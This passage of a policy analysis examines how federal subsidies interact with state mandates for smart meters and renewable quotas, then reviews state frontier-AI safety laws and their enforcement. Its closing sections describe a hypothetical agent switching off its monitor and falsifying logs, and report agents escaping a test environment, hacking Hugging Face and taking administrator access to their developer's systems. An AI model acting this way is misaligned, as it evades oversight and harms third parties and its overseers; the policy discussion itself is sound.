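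The lack of year effects in the adoption equation makes this worse. Gao and Zhang list them only for the second stage of their analysis, which concerns energy savings. Smart meters were spreading across the whole country throughout these years, so anything that began in 2010 will seem to have worked when compared with 2007 to 2009 and to have failed when compared with 2016 to 2020. Their model controls for income per head, which tends to rise over time and has a very large coefficient, so it may have absorbed part of the national trend, but it is a crude substitute for year effects.

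The studies also differ on which utilities the state policies applied to. Strong applied the measure of state support only to investor-owned utilities, since municipal ones generally don't need a commission's approval. Gao and Zhang gave every utility in a state the same count. Fewer than 5% of their utilities are investor-owned and 63% are municipal, so many of the utilities in a state with a smart-meter order may have been free to ignore it. Their regression also gives a small-town utility the same weight as one with a million customers, although investor-owned companies served 72% of US electricity customers in 2017.

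Differences in utility ownership alone could have created the interaction between federal grants and state actions. Investor-owned utilities make up a somewhat larger share of grant recipients than of other utilities. If state orders mainly affected the utilities they bound, state actions would seem to have a larger effect among grant recipients simply because a larger share of them was bound. Gao and Zhang's adoption model has no ownership term that could distinguish this from a real effect of combining the two policies.

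A count of policies also leaves out what they require. An order to consider smart meters counts as much as a guarantee of cost recovery. Gao and Zhang's examples of state action include rules that let customers refuse a smart meter, which should lower adoption if they have any effect. Both studies cite earlier research in which the number of policies rose with their strictness. That makes a count reasonable as a rough measure of effort, but it doesn't show which kind of mandate makes federal money more effective.

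### The authors' checks

Gao and Zhang say they repeated the analysis with ordinary random effects, with fixed effects and with first differences, which relate year-to-year changes in adoption to changes in policy. They report that the coefficients were consistent in sign, size and significance. These checks address some of the objections above, especially the fixed-effects version, which removes lasting differences between utilities. But the results are available only on request, so readers can't see whether the interaction remains when the model accounts for national trends. Zhou and Matisoff also repeated their analysis, using a combined count of all state policies and a count without the privacy policies. They describe the results as largely consistent and offer the details on request.

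The two positive results are not fully independent, because Gao and Zhang took their state policy data for 2007 to 2012 from Zhou and Matisoff's study. Any mistake in those data would affect both papers, in the years when utilities were spending much of the grant money. Gao and Zhang also wrongly criticise Zhou and Matisoff for measuring state policy with a yes-or-no variable, when they used counts.

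Gao and Zhang warn that their data are observational and that unmeasured factors could have influenced the results. The evidence supports a positive association between adoption and the combination of grants with state policy, but it does not establish that the combination caused the extra adoption. The figure of 2 points per state action is too fragile to use in a budget.

### Smart meters and energy savings

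Gao and Zhang also asked whether smart meters save energy. A utility that cares about efficiency may both install smart meters and run generous rebate schemes, so a direct comparison of adoption and savings could credit the meters with savings that came from the rebates. To avoid this, they used grants and state policies as instruments. They predicted each utility's adoption from the grant, the state's actions and the interaction between them, then related energy savings to predicted rather than actual adoption.

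The method assumes that grants and state policies affect energy savings only through smart meters, which is hard to believe here. According to Strong, the grant programme also paid for about 260,000 programmable thermostats and 408,000 devices that let utilities switch customers' equipment off remotely. States that promote smart meters may also press utilities to run efficiency programmes. These doubts don't affect the interaction term for adoption, which comes from the first stage of the analysis.

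The size of the effect is also unclear. Gao and Zhang's results table gives a coefficient of 0.012, which means that one more percentage point of adoption goes with 1.2% more energy savings. Their discussion gives a coefficient of 0.044 and an increase of 4.8%, which they equate to about 2,300 kilowatt-hours on average. They do not explain the difference. On the same baseline, the table's figure would be about 575 kilowatt-hours. Neither amount is large. The higher one apparently covers a whole utility, but it is about a fifth of the roughly 10,700 kilowatt-hours an average household used in 2020, by the national totals they cite.

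"Savings" here means the reductions that utilities report from their efficiency programmes, such as rebates for better appliances. Total electricity use could rise even as these savings grew.

Household studies give little reason to expect that a smart meter alone will cut energy use. *Can Digitalization Improve Public Services?* (Meeks, Pless and Wang, 2026) cites research by Brandon and colleagues and by List and colleagues that found no significant effect of smart technology on energy use in American and British homes.

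Households use less electricity when peak prices rise. *Leapfrogging Smart Meters* (Myers, 2020) describes a Japanese experiment in which households had smart meters and in-home displays showing the current price. On selected days, the researchers raised the peak price from about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour to between 65 and 105 cents. Households cut their use by 14% at the lowest of these prices and by 17% at the highest. The meters made this pricing possible, but a utility that installs them and keeps a flat rate shouldn't expect the same result.

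Reducing peak demand is also different from reducing emissions. Zhou and Matisoff cite an estimate that smart meters and time-varying prices nationwide could lower peak demand by up to 11.5%. They also cite a finding that, in some regions, as much as 80% of the shifted demand could move to coal-fired plants, which would raise carbon emissions.

### What utilities and customers gained

The best evidence of benefits concerns how utilities run their networks. About 5% to 6% of the electricity generated in the United States is never billed, because some is lost as heat in the wires and some through theft or faulty meters. Meeks and colleagues tested whether smart meters reduced these losses. They compared utilities before and after installation with others that had not installed smart meters at the time, and corrected for trends that began before installation. Their main sample contains 1,304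 utilities and excludes those that adopted before 2010 or after 2016, according to the paper's online appendix.

Loss rates fell by 3.8% on average, and by 5.8% after three years. The 3.8% is a proportion of the losses, so the average improvement is only about 0.2% of the electricity supplied. Revenue rose by 0.9% on average, and by 1.7% after three years. The appendix reports an estimated effect close to zero for utilities that already had very low losses. This supports the method, because those utilities had little to gain from smart meters.

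The extra revenue came from billing more electricity per customer, which customers would not necessarily have welcomed. Old mechanical meters slow down with age and under-record consumption, and smart meters also help utilities detect theft and pursue unpaid bills. Meeks and colleagues argue that customers may value accurate bills, but accurate bills would be higher for many households. The increase in billed electricity was smaller where utilities offered time-varying prices or paid customers to reduce demand at busy times.

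Customers did get more reliable power. In Texas, where Meeks and colleagues had data on individual power lines, outages became 6.8% to 7.8% shorter after utilities installed smart meters, but not less frequent. A smart meter can show a utility where the power has failed, which helps repair crews, but it doesn't prevent the causes of outages, such as trees falling on lines.

Utilities also had to change how they worked. In areas where smart meters spread, the number of meter readers fell and the number of computing and mathematical workers rose. Meeks and colleagues take this as a sign that utilities were hiring people who could use the new data. But their employment figures cover all industries in each area, so it's unclear whether utilities did the hiring.

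Many of the benefits that politicians promised to households depended on features that utilities seldom offered. President Obama announced the grants in October 2009 with the promise that families could follow their consumption by the hour and save money when prices were high. Nine years later, only about 2% of customers had time-of-use rates, a figure Myers took from an interview with a Department of Energy official. Myers favours private alternatives such as smart thermostats, but Strong's data also show low enrolment. The grant-funded installations led about 417,000 customers to join a time-varying rate, which is less than 3% of the number of meters. The working-paper version of Meeks, Pless and Wang (2023) cited a report that, a decade after installation, fewer than 3% of the meters funded by the Recovery Act had real-time data features switched on.

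Connecticut Power and Light wanted to install smart meters for 1.2 million customers and expected much of the benefit to come from lower demand at peak times. According to Myers, the state's regulators objected in a draft order that many of the costs and benefits rested on forecasts and theoretical assumptions. Delaware customers heard that smart meters would not raise their costs, but a ratepayer advocate told Myers that monthly bills rose by about a dollar. Strong concludes that the costs and benefits were more uncertain than people first thought, and that some of the policy support for smart meters was premature.

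No study has tested whether grants and state policies together improved losses, outages or bills by more than the sum of their separate effects. Meeks and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the interaction found for installed meters would extend to these outcomes, because the fall in losses came mainly from government-owned utilities. Many of these, like Sacramento's, don't need a state commission's permission to buy meters.

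## Renewable energy quotas and federal tax credits

Most state smart-meter orders let utilities decide how many meters to buy. A renewable portfolio standard instead sets the share of electricity that utilities must get from renewable sources. Federal tax credits have also subsidised many of the wind and solar farms used to meet these quotas. Whether the credits increase renewable generation depends on how firmly the quota fixes the quantity.

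### How the quotas and credits work

Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia have a renewable portfolio standard, and 16 have final targets of at least half of retail sales, according to *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards* (Barbose, 2026). The standards apply to the companies that sell electricity to customers. Each megawatt-hour from an approved renewable source creates one certificate, which the generator can sell with the electricity or separately. A retailer with a 20% quota must hand in two certificates for every ten megawatt-hours it sells.

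In many states, a retailer without enough certificates can pay a fixed penalty for each missing one. *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost-Effective Carbon Abatement?* (Greenstone and Nath, 2021) puts the average penalty at about $50 per megawatt-hour, about half of the average revenue per megawatt-hour in 2011. The penalty caps the price of certificates, since no retailer would pay more for a certificate than for the penalty.

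The federal government has offered two main credits. The production tax credit reduces a company's tax by a fixed amount for each kilowatt-hour it generates. The investment tax credit reduces the tax by a share of the cost of building a plant. Neither depends on whether the state has a quota.

### A $20 credit under a quota of 100 units

Suppose a state requires 100 units of renewable electricity and each unit costs $30 more to produce than ordinary power. Generators won't build unless someone covers the $30, so certificates sell for $30 and electricity customers pay $3,000 in total. Congress then introduces a tax credit of $20 a unit. Generators now need only another $10, and competition between them brings the certificate price down to $10. Retailers still buy 100 certificates because the law requires it. The credit shifts $2,000 of the cost from customers to taxpayers, and the state gets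 no more renewable electricity than before.

A $40 credit would more than cover the extra cost, so companies would build on every suitable site, say enough for 150 units. Certificates would then be worthless, and the quota would have no effect.

The result changes if the state lets retailers pay a $15 penalty instead of buying a certificate. With no federal credit, they all pay the penalty and nobody builds anything, because generators need $30 and can get at most $15 for a certificate. The $20 credit alone isn't enough either. But a generator that can collect both the credit and the certificate price gets up to $35, so all 100 units are built.

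| Case | Neither | Credit only | Quota only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 credit, strict quota | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $40 credit, strict quota | 0 | 150 | 100 | 150 | −100 |
| $20 credit, quota with $15 penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 |

The zero in the top row depends on every site having the same cost. Suppose instead that the extra cost rises evenly from $0 at the best site to $30 at the hundredth unit. The $20 credit alone would then produce 67 units. Adding it to a strict quota still leaves the total at 100, so I is −67 and the two policies are substitutes.

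Varied costs also weaken the case for complementarity. With a penalty of $9, the quota alone would yield 30 units, the credit alone 67, and both together 97, exactly the sum of the two. In this example, a weak quota and a subsidy are complementary only when many projects face a similar shortfall that neither payment can cover alone.

Fischer and Preonas trace the problem with strict quotas to how prices are set under each policy. Congress sets the value of a tax credit, which doesn't change with state policy, but the market price of a certificate falls when another policy makes renewable power cheaper. A generator's income per unit is the electricity price plus the certificate price plus the credit. If the quota fixes how many units the state needs, it also fixes the income per unit that the last generator needed to meet the quota must receive, so a larger credit lowers the price of certificates,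 electricity or both.

Most quotas are a share of sales rather than a fixed amount. A subsidy makes electricity cheaper, so customers use more of it. If consumption in a state with a 20% quota rises from 500 units to 505, renewable output goes from 100 to 101 and other output from 400 to 404. Adding the subsidy to the quota therefore slightly increases fossil fuel use.

Something similar happens under a cap on emissions, where power companies need a tradable allowance for each ton they emit. A subsidy for wind reduces demand for allowances and lowers their price, but total emissions stay at the cap. Coal plants benefit most from the lower price, because they need more allowances than gas plants for the same amount of electricity.

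### When federal money can still add something

Texas met its final quota in 2008, seven years early, and Barbose attributes none of the state's renewable growth since then to the quota. When a quota has already been met, a federal credit keeps its full effect because there is no certificate price for it to lower. But the quota then contributes nothing, so the two policies are additive only in a trivial sense.

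Low penalties leave more room for quotas and tax credits to have a joint effect. Delaware and Maryland have had large shortfalls because retailers there can pay less per missing certificate than retailers in neighbouring states. Maryland's penalty for solar certificates was $55 per megawatt-hour in 2025 and fell to $45 in 2026. A federal credit could make some solar projects viable at that price. Waivers have a similar effect. One utility in New Mexico has repeatedly obtained them for its solar requirement, so its official quota is a poor guide to what it will build.

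Federal tax credits can have two further effects when a quota rises over time. Retailers can often save surplus certificates for later years, so a credit may bring construction forward even if it doesn't change the total eventually built. Cheaper compliance may also make legislators more willing to raise the quota. California raised its quota from 20% in 2010 to 60% by 2030, but the studies discussed below do not test whether federal credits encouraged such increases.

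Investors may also need both sources of income before financing a project. Fischer and Preonas cite a 2008 International Energy Agency report, which found that federal credits and state policies together had contributed to rapid growth in US wind power in 2005, but that neither had "been sufficient in isolation". This resembles the $15 penalty in the example. However, the agency compared countries' policies and growth rates, so its finding isn't an estimate of the interaction.

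Even a strict quota can leave the choice of technology open. If all renewable sources earn the same certificate, retailers buy the cheapest, which in Texas was wind. A federal credit for solar alone would replace some of the wind with solar without changing the total amount of renewable energy. The credit might be worth its cost if solar had more room to improve than wind. Some states also promote solar by giving each unit several certificates or by setting a separate solar quota.

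Research funding can also help, because companies invest too little in new technology when competitors can copy the results, and a quota doesn't correct that. Fischer and Preonas describe a model of the US electricity sector by Fischer and Newell in which the government pays half the cost of renewable research and adds a small production subsidy. With these subsidies, the carbon price needed to cut emissions by 4.8% is 36% lower, and the savings exceed the cost of the subsidies. Most of the gain comes from the research funding. The production subsidy justified by the model is much smaller than the usual ones, so the model gives little support for large credits for a mature technology such as wind.

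### State rules inside a national standard

Members of Congress have introduced more than 70 proposals for a national renewable quota, and none has become law. If one had passed, states with stricter quotas might have achieved very little, for reasons Goulder and Stavins (2011) explain in *Challenges from State-Federal Interactions in US Climate Change Policy*.

If two states each use 1,000 units of electricity under a national quota of 10%, with certificates that companies can trade across state lines, together they need 200 renewable units. Suppose one state then raises its own quota to 15%, so its retailers buy 150 units instead of 100. They sell their 50 surplus national certificates to retailers in the other state, who then need to buy only 50 renewable units. Goulder and Stavins call this "emissions leakage", and here it is 100% because the total is still 200. The total cost rises because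 the stricter state has to use more expensive sites.

Banning trade in national certificates would stop the leakage, but companies could no longer build wherever it was cheapest. Congress could instead exempt states with stricter programmes from the national one, or forbid state programmes. Preemption of state AI laws raises different issues, which a later section covers.

Goulder and Stavins also point out that this leakage doesn't occur when the federal policy is a price, such as a carbon tax. If one state adds a stricter rule, companies elsewhere still face the same tax and have no reason to relax. A federal tax credit works in much the same way, so a state quota can add to what the credit achieves. In the version of the example with varied costs, the $20 credit alone produces 67 units, and a strict quota raises that to 100, the same amount the quota would produce without the credit.

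Car makers provide a more realistic case of leakage. Fourteen states planned to limit greenhouse gas emissions per mile from new cars, with cuts of about 30% by 2016 and 45% by 2020. A federal fuel-economy standard already applied to each manufacturer's national average, so a company that sold more efficient cars in the strict states could sell more large, inefficient ones elsewhere and still meet the federal standard.

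Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2009), in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations*, simulated the car market and found that leakage would offset 70% to 80% of the reduction from new cars in the strict states. Goulder and Stavins cite a figure of about 65% from the same work, plus another 5% because drivers would keep older cars longer. The published version (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2012) estimated that these effects roughly double the cost of each ton avoided. Nobody could check these modeled figures against actual results, because in May 2009 the Obama administration agreed to tighten the federal standard and the states dropped the first phase of their plan.

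That agreement is also an example of a state rule strengthening a federal one. Manufacturers did not want different standards in different states, so they accepted a stricter national standard. The simulation models the leakage under a fixed federal rule but not this political effect, which may have mattered more.

### Studies of the credit and state policies together

Shrimali, Lynes and Indvik (2015), in *Wind Energy Deployment in the U.S.*, describe their study as the first to estimate how the federal production credit changed the effect of state policies. They used the wind capacity added each year in each of the 50 states from 1990 to 2011. They found that the credit alone added an average of 1.4 gigawatts a year nationwide. They also found that when the credit was available, a mandatory green power option, a state policy requiring utilities to offer customers renewable electricity as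 an option, added 200 megawatts a year in a state.

An earlier conference summary, Shrimali, Lynes and Indvik's *The role of federal and state policies in wind energy deployment*, reports that most of the impact usually credited to state policies came through their interaction with the federal credit. For example, under a quota set in megawatts of capacity, each megawatt required led to about 0.8 megawatts of wind. Estimates of the credit's own effect ranged from 1.5 to 5 gigawatts a year, so they depended heavily on the details of the model.

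The green power result fits the theory well, since that policy does not fix the quantity. The result for capacity quotas is harder to explain, because a strict quota should leave little for the credit to add. Timing may explain it. Congress let the production credit lapse several times in these years, and wind construction rose and fell with it. A utility with several years to meet its quota would build while the credit was available. The regression would then show a positive interaction even if the credit had no effect on how much the utility had built by the deadline.

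The estimate also rests on the few years when the credit lapsed or returned, because the credit was the same in every state in any given year. According to the conference summary, a few responsive states often drive national results of this kind. Policies seemed effective in the windy Midwest and ineffective in the Northeast.

### What the quotas achieved and cost

Nationally, renewable generation other than hydropower grew by 836 terawatt-hours (836 million megawatt-hours) between 2000 and 2025, and state standards required 332 terawatt-hours, or 40%, of that growth. Barbose reports these figures but does not claim that the standards caused the growth. Some of it would have happened without them, and some projects outside that 40% may have benefited from an industry that the standards helped to build.

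Economists disagree about the size of the causal effect. Deschenes, Malloy and McDonald (2023), in *Causal Effects of Renewable Portfolio Standards on Renewable Investments and Generation*, compared states that adopted a standard with states that had not yet done so or never did, from 1990 to 2019. Adoption raised a state's wind capacity by 600 to 1,200 megawatts on average. The higher figure is 44% of the average wind capacity in adopting states in 2019. They found no significant effect on solar. The effect on wind grew over time, averaging 241 megawatts in the first five years and 1,210 in years six to eleven. These estimates were generally statistically significant only in the version with the most control variables.

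Feldman and Levinson (2023), in *Renewable Portfolio Standards*, found a much smaller effect. In one version of their model, the standards accounted for at most 11% of the electricity generated from wind since 2000 and none of the solar. Munasib (2016) compared each early-adopting state with a weighted mix of other states and found that the standard had increased renewable capacity only in Texas.

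The studies disagree partly because they cover different years. Several that found little effect used data only up to 2015. According to Deschenes and colleagues, the average requirement, after subtracting renewable plants that already existed, doubled between 2015 and 2019. If new capacity also takes more than five years to appear, data ending in 2015 will exclude much of it.

Many quotas also required less than they seemed to. Greenstone and Nath calculate that seven years after adoption, the average standard required 5.6% of electricity to be renewable, but existing plants already covered more than half of that, leaving a net requirement of 2.2%. Such a small requirement would be expected to have a weak effect on construction, so the weak effect doesn't show that a stricter quota would fail.

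Trade in certificates creates a further difficulty, because one state's quota may lead to construction in another. The District of Columbia, for example, will have a 100% quota by 2032 but has no large power plants. Feldman and Levinson therefore counted demand for certificates from other states as well as from a plant's own state. They also worried that states with plenty of wind may adopt quotas because their wind industry is already growing, which would make the quotas look more effective than they are. To correct for this, they predicted each state's demand for certificates from political, economic, geographic and weather data. It is hard to find predictors that don't also affect renewable growth directly, and Feldman and Levinson describe some of their results as fragile or even implausible.

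Federal credits can also weaken a state quota through certificate trading. Suppose the credit has already paid for 60 units of wind in neighbouring states with no quota. If a state with a quota of 100 accepts certificates from those wind farms, its retailers need only 40 units from new projects. Its customers still pay for 100 certificates, and the owners of the existing wind farms receive a windfall.

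None of these three studies measures how the standards interact with federal credits. Deschenes and colleagues remove the credit's influence by comparing states in the same year, which works if the credit affects states with and without standards equally. If the credit worked better in states with standards, some of the 600 to 1,200 megawatts would be due to the credit and the standards together.

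Estimates of cost vary widely too. Barbose puts the average cost of compliance at about 5% of customers' bills, with less than 1% in seven states and more than 10% in four. Greenstone and Nath found that electricity prices were 11% higher seven years after a state adopted a standard, and 17% higher after twelve years. Barbose mostly counts the direct cost of certificates, penalties and contracts, while Greenstone and Nath's estimates also include indirect costs, such as new transmission lines and backup when there is little wind or sun. Federal tax credits covered part of the cost in both cases, so the full cost was higher than what customers paid.

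Greenstone and Nath also estimated that emissions fell by 10% to 25% within seven years, at a cost to customers of $60 to $300 per ton. That fall is two to six times larger than if each new unit of renewable power had replaced a unit of coal power. They suggest that the standards changed which other plants ran. The larger fall could also mean that the adopting states were moving away from coal for other reasons.

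### Congress withdraws the credits

On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a budget law that cut short the wind and solar credits, which would otherwise have begun to phase out in 2032 or later. Companies could keep the credits by starting construction by July 4, 2026 and finishing within four years, according to Hering and Errick (2026). Projects that started later must be in service by the end of 2027. The changes to the credits should save the federal government about $499 billion between 2025 and 2034, Piedmont Exedra reported.

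Ending the federal tax credits reverses the worked example. In states with a strict quota, construction should stay steady while certificate prices rise, from $10 back to $30 in the example. In states with a slack quota or none, construction should fall unless wind and solar can compete without the credits. Where penalties are low, more retailers should choose to pay them instead of buying certificates.

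It is too early to see most of this. Wind and solar farms that qualified in time can still receive a credit if they enter service in 2028, 2029 or 2030, as the law firm McGuireWoods explained in *Tax Bill Enacted on July 4, 2025 Contains Scaled-back Renewable Energy Provisions*. The deadline also gave companies a reason to start early, so construction may look healthy for a few years and then drop.

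The 2025 figures are therefore a baseline. Companies added 43 gigawatts of renewable capacity that year, of which about 15 gigawatts, or 34%, was linked to state standards, compared with 60% to 70% in earlier years. In the Northeast, almost all new capacity served a state standard. But Texas, Oklahoma and Iowa have built 62% of the country's new wind capacity over the past decade, according to Carbon Brief's *How US renewable energy growth persists despite federal policy uncertainty*. Texas passed its quota long ago, and Iowa's original requirement was only 105 megawatts. If the credits still made a large difference, their loss should be most visible in states like these.

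Certificate prices have not yet risen as the example predicts. In the mid-Atlantic states they fell by about $10 in 2025, to around $25 per megawatt-hour, partly because New Jersey froze its quota. In New England they stayed near $40, just below the penalty in the larger states. The penalty caps the price, so certificate prices there can't rise enough to replace a lost federal credit. Retailers may pay more penalties while developers build fewer wind farms.

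The states have also been changing their quotas, which the example assumed were fixed. Since January 2025, Arizona has repealed its standard, Connecticut has reduced its main requirement, and North Carolina has dropped Duke Energy's 2030 target for clean electricity while keeping the one for 2050, but Maine has extended one of its targets to 2040. Barbose counts 187 bills on these standards in that period, 16 of which became law, and doesn't attribute any of them to the federal cutback. But existing laws will require about 70 terawatt-hours of new supply a year until 2030, compared with about 20 a year over the past five years. As customers pay more of the cost, other legislatures may lower their targets. The federal money would then have mattered after all, because it made the quotas affordable enough to keep.

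Theory clearly predicts that federal money adds little over the life of a given quota, because the quota already fixes the quantity, and the evidence doesn't contradict this. Money can add much where a mandate leaves quantity or quality open. Smart-meter orders mostly left the quantity open, which may be why studies of them found a positive interaction between funding and mandates.

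## What state AI safety laws require

State AI safety laws mostly require disclosure and incident reports. They leave the company to decide how much to do, as did the orders that made utilities file a smart-meter plan. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that also requires yearly outside audits.

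### Which companies the laws cover

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The revenue test exempts small companies from those duties, along with any well-financed laboratory that trains a very capable model but sells little.

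New York eventually adopted a similar definition. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendment, signed on March 27, 2026, defines large developers by revenue instead of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so a Californian company whose model New Yorkers use will have to follow both states' laws.

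### What developers must publish

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does to reduce that risk. It must also cover the security of unreleased models and the dangers of using a model inside the company. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. These include help with making biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control.

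The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model. In that report, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

This arrangement lets each developer write much of the standard the state will hold it to. A detailed framework is therefore easier to violate than a vague one. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It did not measure the quality of the companies' frameworks.

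The RAISE Act likewise makes large developers publish frameworks that explain their thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a dangerous result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this restriction to late amendments.

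### Tests and outside audits

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a model to pass a test. California's legislature had passed a tougher bill in 2024 that required a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said it would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

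Illinois has gone further than either. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. It requires large AI companies to develop risk frameworks and undergo yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago reported in *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The audits examine developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without establishing that the tests were good or that the model is safe.

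California has so far regulated AI auditors. SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars anyone who isn't on it from carrying out the audits the law covers. As Xinhua describes them in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), these laws determine who may audit but don't order frontier developers to hire an auditor. Connecticut and Virginia also have audit frameworks that recognise independent verifiers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Another California law, SB 1119, does require independent audits, but only of how safe companion chatbots are for children. Colorado's AI act, which its legislature has since rewritten, concerns automated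 decisions about individuals.

| Law | Disclosure | Incident reporting | Testing or audit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Safety framework; report with each new model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | No outside test or audit | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety framework | Within 72 hours | No test to pass | In force from January 1, 2027 |
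| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Risk framework | Adds reporting duties | Yearly independent audit | Signed July 2026 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | – | – | Rules for verifiers and auditors | Signed September 2026; registry due by 2029 |

Illinois laws passed in May normally take effect the following January unless they set another date, so yearly audits are unlikely to produce much evidence before 2027.

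### One incident in California

Suppose that engineers at a large frontier developer discover that an AI agent, while doing ordinary coding work, has switched off the software that monitors it and falsified its logs. The company must first decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
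- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody has been hurt, so only the last category could apply. The company is the first to judge whether the deception shows a materially higher risk. If it decides the deception does not, it files nothing, and the state may never learn of the incident.

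If the incident qualifies, the company has 15 days from discovery to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of the model. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. The public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California (2025).

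The office can pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The public can't obtain it under California's records law, though from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify companies.

SB 53 does not let the office make the company pause training or withdraw the model. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. A company that followed its framework and reported on time would owe nothing under SB 53, however bad the incident. The maximum penalty for a violation is only 0.2% of the revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million threshold.

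New York's deadline is shorter and its penalties for repeated violations are higher. Developers there will have 72 hours to report and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

### The Hugging Face attack

The first prominent test of SB 53's reporting rules came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the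 hack* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

SB 53's definitions help explain this result. Two of the four categories require death or injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk. An attack on a company's computers can be serious without meeting any of these conditions. The deception category comes closest to covering such an attack, but it depends on a judgment about catastrophic risk, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about that.

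In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would apparently not cover an agent that broke into its own developer's systems, although the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's agents did this too and gained administrator-level access.

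On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a version of the kill switch from the vetoed 2024 bill, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols, sometimes by working together. Two months later, the governor announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These plans are less secure than a law for now, because an executive order can direct agencies, but the agencies generally need authority from a statute to impose new duties on private companies.

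### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, a watchdog group made the earliest public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity, and the group said the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's published framework required at that level. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. Although an allegation is not a finding, the dispute shows how disclosure can have an effect even when the law sets no technical standard, because outsiders could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it did.

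California's largest case against a frontier developer, however, rests at least mainly on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on November 16. The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53.

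The older laws have practical advantages. The Hugging Face attack apparently triggered no reporting duty, so a claim that OpenAI had failed to report it would have been weak. SB 53 also mainly provides for fines, whereas Bonta is using the older laws to seek an injunction and "abatement", an order to remove the nuisance. If the state wins, a judge could require changes to how OpenAI tests its models.

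The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face reported it days later, and that OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of those incidents if, like the Hugging Face attack, they injured nobody.

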